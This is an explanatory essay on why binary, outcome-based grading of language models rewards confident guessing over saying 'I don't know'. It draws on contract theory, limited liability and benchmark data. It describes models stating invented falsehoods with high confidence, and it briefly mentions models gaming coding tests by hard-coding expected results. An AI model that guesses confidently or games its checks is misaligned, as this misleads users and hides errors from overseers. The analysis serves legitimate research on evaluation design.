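# Limited liability for language models: why outcome rewards encourage confident guessing

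## How models are rewarded and what limited liability means

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of their answers are hallucinations, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute the persistence of hallucinations to how models are scored. Most of the popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that admits it doesn't know. Firms and fund managers are in a similar position when they keep their gains while other people bear their losses. Economists call this limit on losses limited liability.

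The falsehoods can be specific. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

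### From predicting text to earning a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently.

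Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false, as OpenAI pointed out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The network sees only examples of fluent writing. It can learn spelling from them because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that the rate of hallucination should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The falsehoods therefore begin in pretraining, before the model receives any rewards. Later stages of training ought to remove them, and rewards are one reason they survive.

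One of those later stages is reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with another question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer to read. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where a program can do this: mathematics (algebra software or a proof checker), computer code (test runs), factual questions (a database lookup), and games (the final result).

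Such a program usually gives an outcome reward, a training score that depends only on whether the grader judges the final answer correct. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but an outcome reward doesn't score that reasoning, so a model gets the same reward whether it reaches the right number by sound steps or by a lucky guess. The grader can also be wrong. Code may pass every test and still contain a bug, and Kalai and colleagues note that when a second language model does the grading, it sometimes accepts long wrong answers to math problems.

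Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including abstention, earns 0. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the typical values as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. Using −1 instead of 0 changes little in a scheme with only two values, because "I don't know" is not a correct answer and so also earns −1. A model risks losing reward by guessing only when the scheme has a third value and scores abstention above error.

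As Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) explain in *Honesty Is a Race*, a common training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group of eight answers under binary grading has three right answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average score is 3/8. Each right answer scores 5/8 above the average and becomes more likely. Each wrong answer scores 3/8 below it and becomes less likely, so training does discourage errors. But the "I don't know" also scores 3/8 below the average, so training discourages it just as strongly. A wrong answer therefore carries no penalty relative to abstaining, though it does carry one relative to the group's average.

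Under binary grading, the model's stated confidence also has no effect on its score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician A. P. Dawid, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from both knowledge and accuracy. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model that answered every question wrongly, but gave each answer a confidence of 0%, would have no calibration error.

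### Principals, agents and a floor on losses

Economists study rewards in terms of a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, whose behaviour it shapes. These might be an owner and a manager, or a client and a builder. Problems arise because the two want different things and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. In the standard model, the principal commits to a contract, the agent takes an action the principal does not see, and the principal pays according to the outcome, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) explains that payment depends on the outcome because the principal can observe nothing else. An outcome reward for a language model has the same form as this contract.

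In most of these principal-agent models, the hidden action is effort, and the principal worries that the agent will shirk. With language models, the hidden part is whether an answer came from knowledge or luck, which a developer may not be able to tell even after reading every word.

Limited liability caps what an agent can lose, whatever harm its action does to others. A shareholder, for example, can lose no more than the price of the shares, however large the company's debts. Contract theorists use a simpler version. In a model that *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) takes from the economist David Sappington's 1983 work, the principal may pay the agent but may never charge him.

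A trader's bonus shows what such a floor does. Suppose a trader at an investment fund keeps a fifth of any gain on his positions and pays none of the losses. He takes a position that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million, so the average result before his bonus is zero. He receives $2 million if the position gains and nothing if it loses, an average of $1 million, whereas he would earn nothing by not trading. The investors gain $8 million or lose $10 million, so they lose an average of $1 million. If he doubles the stake, his average pay and the investors' average loss both double to $2 million.

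His pay is a convex payoff, which means it rises faster on the upside than it falls on the downside, so a wider spread of outcomes raises his average pay. On a graph, it would be flat across all losses and start rising at zero. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) gives a formula with the same shape, in which the agent's total pay under limited liability is the larger of zero and whatever the contract would have paid without the floor. Such a payoff encourages risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier action because others bear most of the loss.

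Binary grading fits that formula. If a right answer is worth 1 to the person who asked, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a wrong answer does her harm worth 3, then taking the larger of each value and zero gives 1, 0 and 0. These are the scores that binary grading awards, so the score counts her gain in full but ignores her loss. The comparison with the trader is imperfect because he can raise his bonus by enlarging a bet, while a right answer earns 1 however unlikely the guess was to be correct. A model can gamble for a higher score only by guessing on more questions.

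### Who plays which part

The developer is the principal. It picks the questions, chooses the grader and decides how many points each kind of answer earns, and the grader applies those rules on the developer's behalf. The trained model is the agent. The user bears the consequences of a wrong answer.

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats the principal as an organisation that adopts a finished model and cannot tell from outside how well the model's behaviour matches what the organisation wants. This suits a buyer's problem, but the developer is a better choice of principal for studying guessing, because the developer, not the buyer, sets the reward.

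The harm a wrong answer does to the user varies greatly from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Binary grading gives both a score of 0. A confident tone adds to the harm. According to *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, a model with a stated confidence of 95 percent that is right half the time is more dangerous than one that simply gets the answer wrong, because its users have no signal that they should seek a second opinion. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student who co-led research on the problem, says in the article that standard training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

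The relationship between developer, model and user differs from the trading desk in two ways. First, the fund's investors are on the principal's side of the contract. They put up the money and lose it when the trader loses, so they have good reason to change his terms. A chatbot's user had no say in the scoring rule, and training was over before she asked her question. Developers do suffer when their products mislead people, since customers leave and some sue, but these losses don't affect the score of the answer that caused them. Second, a trader's limited wealth and the law both restrict how much an employer can recover from him. A training score has no such natural limit, so a developer can set the score for a wrong answer to −3 as easily as 0.

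Saying that a model "prefers" guessing, or that guessing "pays", is shorthand for saying that training makes guessing more likely. Neither phrase assumes that the model wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a model with rewards need not make it want them. In his example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines inside the network led to the trash being in the bin, but need not create a desire for the reward itself. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner applied the point to models that cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. He reads these cases as unintended solutions to the task, not as pursuit of the score for its own sake. One commenter partly disagreed, saying that models such as OpenAI's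 o3 do seem to "want" to solve the task, in a sense closer to the reward than to what the human intended.

The argument about guessing doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because it requires only that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The dispute does affect how a remedy would work. A trader can read a new clause in his contract and change his conduct before anyone invokes it, whereas a scoring rule changes a model by being applied repeatedly to its answers during training. If the developer also writes the rule into the question, the model can respond to it directly.

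### Three ways to return the loss

All three remedies are meant to make the agent bear some of the loss that now falls on the user. Penalty scaling bases the points lost for a wrong answer on the harm the error does and the chance that somebody catches it. The simplest related method is a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common formula for it, which gives a positive score for a correct answer, a neutral one for abstention and a negative one for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only above a certain level of confidence. The idea is old. Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition system should decline to answer.

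Bonding requires the agent to put up something of value before it answers and to forfeit it if the answer turns out wrong. A builder can post a deposit, but a model owns nothing, so the designer has to decide what could serve as its stake. A clawback takes back a reward once the result proves bad, as when a bank recovers a bonus after the trades behind it have failed.

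## Why guessing beats abstaining when errors cost nothing

Whether a model should answer a question or abstain depends on its chance of being right and the cost of being wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Write p for the correctness probability, the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering then earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays when

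p − L(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L).

The fraction L/(1 + L) is the confidence threshold, t. Turning the formula round gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold, L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point makes answering pay above 50%, a penalty of 3 points above 75%, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

Under binary grading, L is 0, so t is also 0 and any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday guesses September 10. It has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, compared with no chance if it says "I don't know". Any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make that guess worse than abstaining. But a model that had narrowed the birthday down to two equally likely dates would still do better by guessing as long as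 the penalty was below one point.

The same arithmetic sets the penalty for multiple-choice exams. A blind guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, so a penalty of 1/(k − 1) points makes its average score zero. That penalty is a third of a point with four options and a ninth with ten. True-or-false questions need a much larger penalty. The model gives the answer it thinks more likely at least a 50% chance of being right, so no penalty below 1 point will make it abstain. OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, along with earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, among those that have deducted marks for errors or given credit for blanks.

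### Chow's rule

The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970) gave the rule for recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. It is usually written in costs instead of points, where a right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection (declining to answer) costs some amount c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − c.

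Subtracting each score from 1 converts it to a loss, which is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and 1 + L for an error. Dividing these losses by 1 + L puts them on Chow's scale, where an abstention has loss c = 1/(1 + L). The threshold 1 − c is then L/(1 + L), as before. Under binary grading c is 1, so abstaining is penalized as much as being wrong, and the system should never abstain.

The rule can be used without knowing exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, a system choosing between two classes needs to know only whether a probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

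The system's estimate of p must still fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that classified remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. With a 3-point penalty for errors, it will answer because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Binary grading never exposes this fault, because when L is 0 the rule is to answer regardless of p, so a model gains nothing by estimating p well.

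*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that penalties ignore how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer, each with a probability of 50%. The first puts its remaining 50% on another wrong answer, and the second puts it on "I don't know". Both receive the same penalty, although the second was much closer to abstaining. The paper proposes a score that uses the whole distribution. That score would measure a model more finely, but the threshold is enough to explain why guessing scores better than abstaining.

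### A hundred questions

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It is certain to answer 60 correctly, and on each of the other 40 its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it gets an average of 10 more right and 30 wrong.

| Policy on the 40 uncertain questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1/3 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
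| Guess | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Abstain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for errors, guessing scores 10 points more than abstaining. The two policies tie at a penalty of 1/3, because the threshold is then exactly 25%, and at a penalty of 1 abstaining scores 20 points more. If each error does the user harm worth 3 points, as in the earlier example, the guessing model is worth 70 − 90 = −20 to its users and the abstaining model is worth 60. A developer who compares only the binary scores would still pick the guessing model.

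Ranking errors below abstentions does not determine how large the penalty for an error should be. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which Kalai and colleagues call a vague ranking. A penalty of 0.01 points per error would fit this ranking, but the confidence threshold for answering would then be about 1%, and the guessing model would still win by 69.7 to 60.

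### Only the gaps between scores matter

The formula for t assumes that abstention earns 0 and a right answer earns 1. For any three scores in which a right answer beats a wrong one, answering pays when p is above

(abstention score − wrong score) / (right score − wrong score).

Adding the same number to all three scores leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying all three by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. So a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining has the same threshold, zero, as one that gives 0, −1 and −1. On the hundred questions, the second scheme gives the guessing model −30 and the abstaining model −40, so the guessing model still leads by 10 points.

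The same holds under GRPO. In the earlier group of eight answers, the second scheme lowers the average from 3/8 to −5/8, but each answer is still as far above or below the average as before, so training changes the model in the same way.

A negative score for errors therefore deters guessing only if abstaining scores higher. Some grading schemes could encourage guessing even more than binary grading does. If a format checker treated "I don't know" as a missing answer and deducted a point, while a wrong answer in the proper format scored 0, the threshold for answering would be −1. A model would then score higher by answering than by abstaining, even with no chance of being right.

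A developer can also get the effect of a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, the threshold is t. Kalai and colleagues convert this scheme into the penalty scheme by subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t. A right answer still earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and an error earns −t/(1 − t), which equals −L.

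Half credit for abstaining should thus match a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. On the 100 questions, half credit gives the guessing model 70 and the abstaining model 60 + 20 = 80. Subtracting half a point per question leaves 20 and 30, and doubling these gives 40 and 60, the scores in the last column of the table. Kalai and colleagues mostly describe the rule to models as credit, because they find it easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to guess only when more than 75% sure.

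This equivalence matters for the comparison with limited liability, because a principal who can pay an agent but never charge him can still discourage gambling by paying him to hold back. The trader in the earlier example earns $1 million on average from a bet that is worthless to the fund, so the fund would have to pay him at least that much to decline it. A developer doesn't have to spend money this way, since it can award a model points for abstaining. Binary grading rewards guessing because it gives abstentions the same zero as errors; a minimum score of zero isn't enough to cause this by itself.

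### The formal result

Kalai and colleagues prove the result for binary grading without assigning any value to p. In their setup, each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response either 0 or 1, with at least one response getting 1. The test-taker knows the question, the possible responses and that grading is binary, but not which responses earn 1. Its beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible graders, which are in effect answer keys. Their Observation 1 is that, whatever those beliefs are, some other response always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

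Under every possible answer key, at least one response that is not an abstention scores 1. The probabilities that each of these responses scores 1 therefore add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many of them, at least one has a positive probability of being right. Its expected score equals that probability, while every abstention scores exactly 0. If there are n candidate answers, the best of them has an expected score of at least 1/n.

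The result holds for models that can search the web, as OpenAI notes, because guessing still beats abstaining whenever the search finds nothing. It also holds for subtler ways of admitting doubt, such as leaving out a shaky detail or asking what the user meant, which score nothing. If the answer key gives an exact date, "sometime in autumn" also scores nothing, while "September 30" might score a point.

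The assumption that some definite answer is right fails on some tests. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asks who likely planted the bomb. The correct answer in the key is that nobody can tell, so binary grading rewards "I don't know."

A more important limit is that Observation 1 describes the best possible response but not how strongly training pushes a model towards it. Suppose a model makes eight independent random guesses at a birthday under GRPO. The chance that any of them is right is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, all eight score 0, so none is above the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The pressure to guess should be much stronger when the model has partial knowledge, such as a one-in-four chance of being right, because most groups of eight guesses will then include a correct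 one.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also looked at how common binary grading is. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. In mid-2025 the researchers checked whether any of ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards gave credit for abstaining.

| Benchmark | Content | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
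|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | The right option | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | The right option | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Meeting each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | An answer equivalent to the key | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | The right option or an exact match | None |
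| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | An answer equivalent to the key | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | The right option | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Code that passes the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro do not offer it as an option. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time, but its main score is accuracy.

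WildBench, the exception, may encourage guessing even more. Under its grading instructions, a response that does not help the user in any meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" would probably fall into the lower band. If a right answer scored 10, a flawed one 5 and an abstention 4, the threshold would be (4 − 5)/(10 − 5), or −20%. This inference is based on the instructions, not on a measurement of how abstentions are scored.

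The sample is small and favors popular leaderboards. One of the four, HELM, comes from a project with hundreds of other evaluations, some of which do accept "I don't know". Benchmarks also differ from training rewards. Kalai and colleagues connect the two by arguing that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, model designs and algorithms, so a model can become suited to benchmarks it never trained on. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it or examine the rewards that developers use in private.

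Even on tests designed to count hallucinations, the measured rate depends on how the scorer treats abstentions. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* examined 3,950 responses from five models to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3% depending on how the scorer handled abstentions, refusals on policy grounds, and responses that the grading model could not clearly classify.

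### Two models on SimpleQA

Real models show the same trade-off as the hundred-question example. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They didn't tell the models how wrong answers would be scored.

GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. Its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

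A very small penalty reverses the order. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.08 points, and GPT-5-mini leads at any higher penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both do worse than a model that abstains on every question, which would score 0.

The figures so far don't show whether GPT-5-mini scored lower because it knew less or because it abstained more. Kalai and colleagues reran the test with a line added to each question, saying that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess. This time GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. That put it slightly ahead of o4-mini, which got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong. So GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first run came from abstaining.

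In the second run, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, its guesses on the questions it had skipped in the first run were right roughly 9% of the time. Scoring by accuracy alone rewards those guesses, but they would not have been worth making if each wrong answer had lost just over a tenth of the credit given for a right one.

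### Changes in scoring during 2026

One widely used ranking moved away from pure accuracy in 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines several benchmarks into a single index and lists each revision in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In January it dropped MMLU-Pro and added AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge. In June it split that test's share of the index into 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucination, and in September it raised these weights to 10% and 5%.

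The second part can outweigh a difference in accuracy, even though it counts for only 5%. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an abstention, on the questions it didn't get right. On the hundred questions, the guessing model would earn 7 of the 10 points for accuracy and none of the 5 for avoiding hallucination, because all its failures were wrong answers. The abstaining model would earn 6 and 5, for a total of 11 points to the guessing model's 7.

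On its own page, AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on net score, with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, with 54. The published rates imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, and that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. As with the two models on SimpleQA, the models' ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

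Most of the index rewards other things. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. Models are told to state their confidence, but only right answers count towards the score, so answering still beats abstaining at any confidence above zero.

Some newer tests penalize errors in some cases but not others. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This gives a model that could otherwise finish the task a reason to leave out doubtful details the task doesn't require. But submitting nothing also scores zero, so a model that has low confidence in the whole document still loses nothing by submitting it.

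## Risk-shifting: how a floor on losses makes gambles attractive

The owner of a company deep in debt, like a model under binary grading, has little to lose by taking a chance. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and asks to borrow $100 million. They argued that nobody would lend it, because he would have a strong incentive to choose investments that pay enormously when they succeed, even if they hardly ever do. He would collect most of the gains while his creditors bore most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compared him to someone playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, who can lose only a very small stake of his own.

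### A firm that owes 100

Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100 and can take on one of two projects. The safe project pays 110 for certain. The risky project pays 200 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing. The lenders collect first and the owners keep whatever is left. If the project pays less than 100, limited liability means the owners don't have to make up the difference.

| Project | Average total value | Lenders' average share | Owners' average share |
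|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Risky | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The owners do better with the risky project, even though it lowers the total value from 110 to 60. The lenders lose 70 on average, of which 20 goes to the owners and 50 disappears. In Jensen and Meckling's general formula, too, the owners' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in the firm's total value. Owners can therefore gain from a project that destroys value, as long as the lenders lose more than the project destroys.

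Which project the owners prefer depends on how much the firm owes. If it owes D instead of 100, the owners get 110 − D from the safe project and an average of 0.3 × (200 − D) from the risky one. The two are equal when D is about 71. With less debt than that, the owners have enough of their own money at risk to prefer the safe project.

If lenders expect the owners to choose the risky project, they will pay only 30 for the firm's promise to repay 100. The owners then get 30 from the lenders and, on average, 30 from the project, for a total of 60. They could have had 110 by committing to the safe project. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owners bear this loss of 50 themselves, as long as lenders foresee the gamble. Lenders can also restrict things like dividends and further borrowing in the terms of the loan. But to protect themselves completely, they would need terms that cover most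 of what the firm does, and they would almost have to run it.

Economists disagreed about how often risk-shifting happens. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had published a similar example in 1972, but thought conflicts between lenders and shareholders were probably unimportant in practice, because investments worth more than they cost usually help both. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question, and that owners could sometimes gain from projects that made the firm as a whole worth less.

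### Equity as an option

If the firm turns out to be worth V, its shareholders receive the larger of zero and V − 100. A call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now, has the same payoff. Jensen and Meckling used the option-pricing theory that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton had recently developed to describe shareholders as holding a right to buy the firm back from its lenders for the amount of the debt. Shareholders use this right and gain 100 if the firm is worth 200, but let it lapse if the firm is worth nothing. Merton had shown that such an option becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens.

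The reason is Jensen's inequality, named after the mathematician Johan Jensen, not the economist. For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. This is easy to prove for max(0, x), the larger of zero and x. Since max(0, x) is never less than zero or x, its average is at least the larger of zero and the average of x.

A second identity gives the size of the effect. Since max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x), taking averages gives

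average of max(0, x) = average of x + average shortfall,

where the shortfall is the amount by which x falls below zero. The floor is therefore worth exactly the average loss that it moves onto other people. In the example, x is V − 100. The risky project makes x equal to 100 with probability 0.3 and −100 with probability 0.7, for an average of −40. The average shortfall is 70, which the lenders bear, and −40 + 70 gives the owners their 30.

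A wider spread of outcomes benefits the owners only if some outcomes fall below the floor. If the safe project paid either 105 or 115 with equal chances, the owners would still get 10 on average. If it paid either 50 or 170, they would get 0 or 70, an average of 35, even though the firm's average value would still be 110.

### The model's threshold and the user's

The same identity applies to a single question. Suppose a model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, a right answer is worth 1 to the user, and a wrong one is worth −3. A guess is then worth 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 to her on average. Binary grading gives the same guess an average score of 0.3. The difference of 2.1 is the expected harm, which binary grading does not count.

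Abstaining is worth 0 to both of them, so the model is already at the floor when it decides whether to answer. It is like a firm that owes 100 and has a safe project that pays exactly 100. The owners get nothing from the safe project, so they prefer any project with some chance of paying more, however poor it is. In the earlier example, the firm could safely earn 110, so its owners had 10 to lose by gambling.

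Write H for the harm of a wrong answer when a right one is worth 1. The user wants an answer when p is above H/(1 + H), by the same reasoning that gave L/(1 + L) as the threshold for the model. The gap between the two thresholds is

H/(1 + H) − L/(1 + L) = (H − L) / ((1 + H)(1 + L)).

With H at 3 and no error penalty, the user's threshold is 75% and the model's is zero, a gap of 75 percentage points. A penalty of 1 point narrows the gap to 25 percentage points, and only a penalty of 3 closes it. Whenever p falls inside the gap, answering raises the model's score but leaves the user worse off than "I don't know" would. Her loss is (1 + H) times the distance between p and her threshold. At p = 0.3 that is 4 × 0.45, or 1.8 again.

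Answers just below the user's threshold do little damage, so the total loss shrinks faster than the gap does. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the user would lose an average of 1.125 points per question under binary grading, compared with a model that answered only above 75%. A penalty of 1 point would narrow the gap to a third of its width and reduce the loss to 0.125, a ninth of what it was. Real questions are not spread so evenly, but the example suggests that even a penalty that is much too small can remove most of the harm.

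The gap also varies with the question. If a wrong answer does a tenth as much harm as a right one does good, the user should want an answer whenever p is above about 9%, and binary grading is close to what she wants. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, she should want one only when p is above 99%.

### The rent of an agent who can't be fined

Jensen and Meckling took the form of the loan as given and asked how the owners would behave. Contract theorists ask what a principal should offer an agent when she can't impose large losses on him. In Sappington (1983), *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about average payoffs. Without a floor on losses, the simple solution is for the agent to pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything he produces. He then bears the whole loss from a bad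 decision, so he decides as an owner would.

The working-paper version, *Limited Liability Contracts*, gives a numerical example in which the agent signs the contract, learns whether conditions are bad or good, and then decides how much to produce. The two conditions are equally likely. In bad conditions the best output is worth 0.5 and costs him 0.25 in effort. In good conditions it is worth 2 and costs him 1. The average surplus is 0.625, and the principal can charge him all of it as a fee. He then breaks even on average but loses 0.375 in bad conditions. If the law lets him walk away from the contract when that happens, the principal can't collect her fee.

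She then has to pay him according to what he produces. In bad conditions, a payment of 0.25 covers his effort. But in good conditions he could produce the same 0.5 with an effort of only 1/16 and keep the other 3/16 of the payment. To get him to produce 2 instead, she has to pay him his cost of 1 plus that 3/16. Economists call this surplus a rent, and the agent earns it only because nobody can charge him. The principal can reduce the rent by asking for less in bad conditions, though this gives up production that is worth more than it costs. Under her best contract, output in bad conditions falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the agent's rent in good conditions falls to about 0.06.

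These losses can be large. *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* compares total welfare when the agent makes the socially best effort with total welfare under the contract the principal offers. Under a standard assumption about how effort affects results, the largest possible ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With two levels, a floor on losses can therefore destroy up to half of the value.

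Sappington's agent doesn't gamble, but a floor on losses makes contracts attractive that encourage gambling. Robert Innes, in *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices* (1990), studied an investor who finances an entrepreneur and can't see how hard he works. Very good results are the strongest evidence of hard work, so the investor would like to concentrate the entrepreneur's pay on those results. Innes showed that if the contract can't let the investor's return fall when the firm earns more, the best contract is debt, under which the investor takes everything up to a fixed amount and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments* (2008) likewise finds that when limited liability or a minimum wage sets the floor on pay, the best contract resembles an option.

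So the contract that gets the most effort out of the agent gives him the same convex payoff as the owners of the indebted firm. It works well if he can choose only how hard to work, but badly if he can also choose how much risk to take. An outcome reward has a similar weakness, because it pushes a model to find the right answer but also to guess when it can't find one.

### Agents who can add risk to their results

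In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) let the agent choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. After working, he privately sees how his output is turning out and can freely swap that result for any gamble with the same average. They give the example of a chief executive who sees that the company is about to miss its earnings target and cuts maintenance or research. The cuts make the company look more profitable now but risk something going badly wrong later.

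Suppose output can be anything from 0 to 200 and the contract pays the agent the larger of zero and output minus 100. An agent whose output is heading for 110 would earn 10. If he gambles instead on getting either 200 or nothing, with a 55% chance of 200, the average output is still 110, but his average pay rises to 55. At any output between 0 and 200, a similar gamble keeps average output the same and brings his average pay to half of it. The principal might as well pay him half the output directly, which costs her the same on average and leaves him no reason to gamble.

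Barron and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever a contract is convex, the agent gambles until his average pay is no longer convex, so the principal gains nothing from the convexity. When the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best contract is linear, paying a constant plus a fixed share of output. If gambling costs the agent something, the best contract can be slightly convex, but not enough to make a gamble worthwhile. That exception offers little help with language models, since writing a guess takes a model very little computation.

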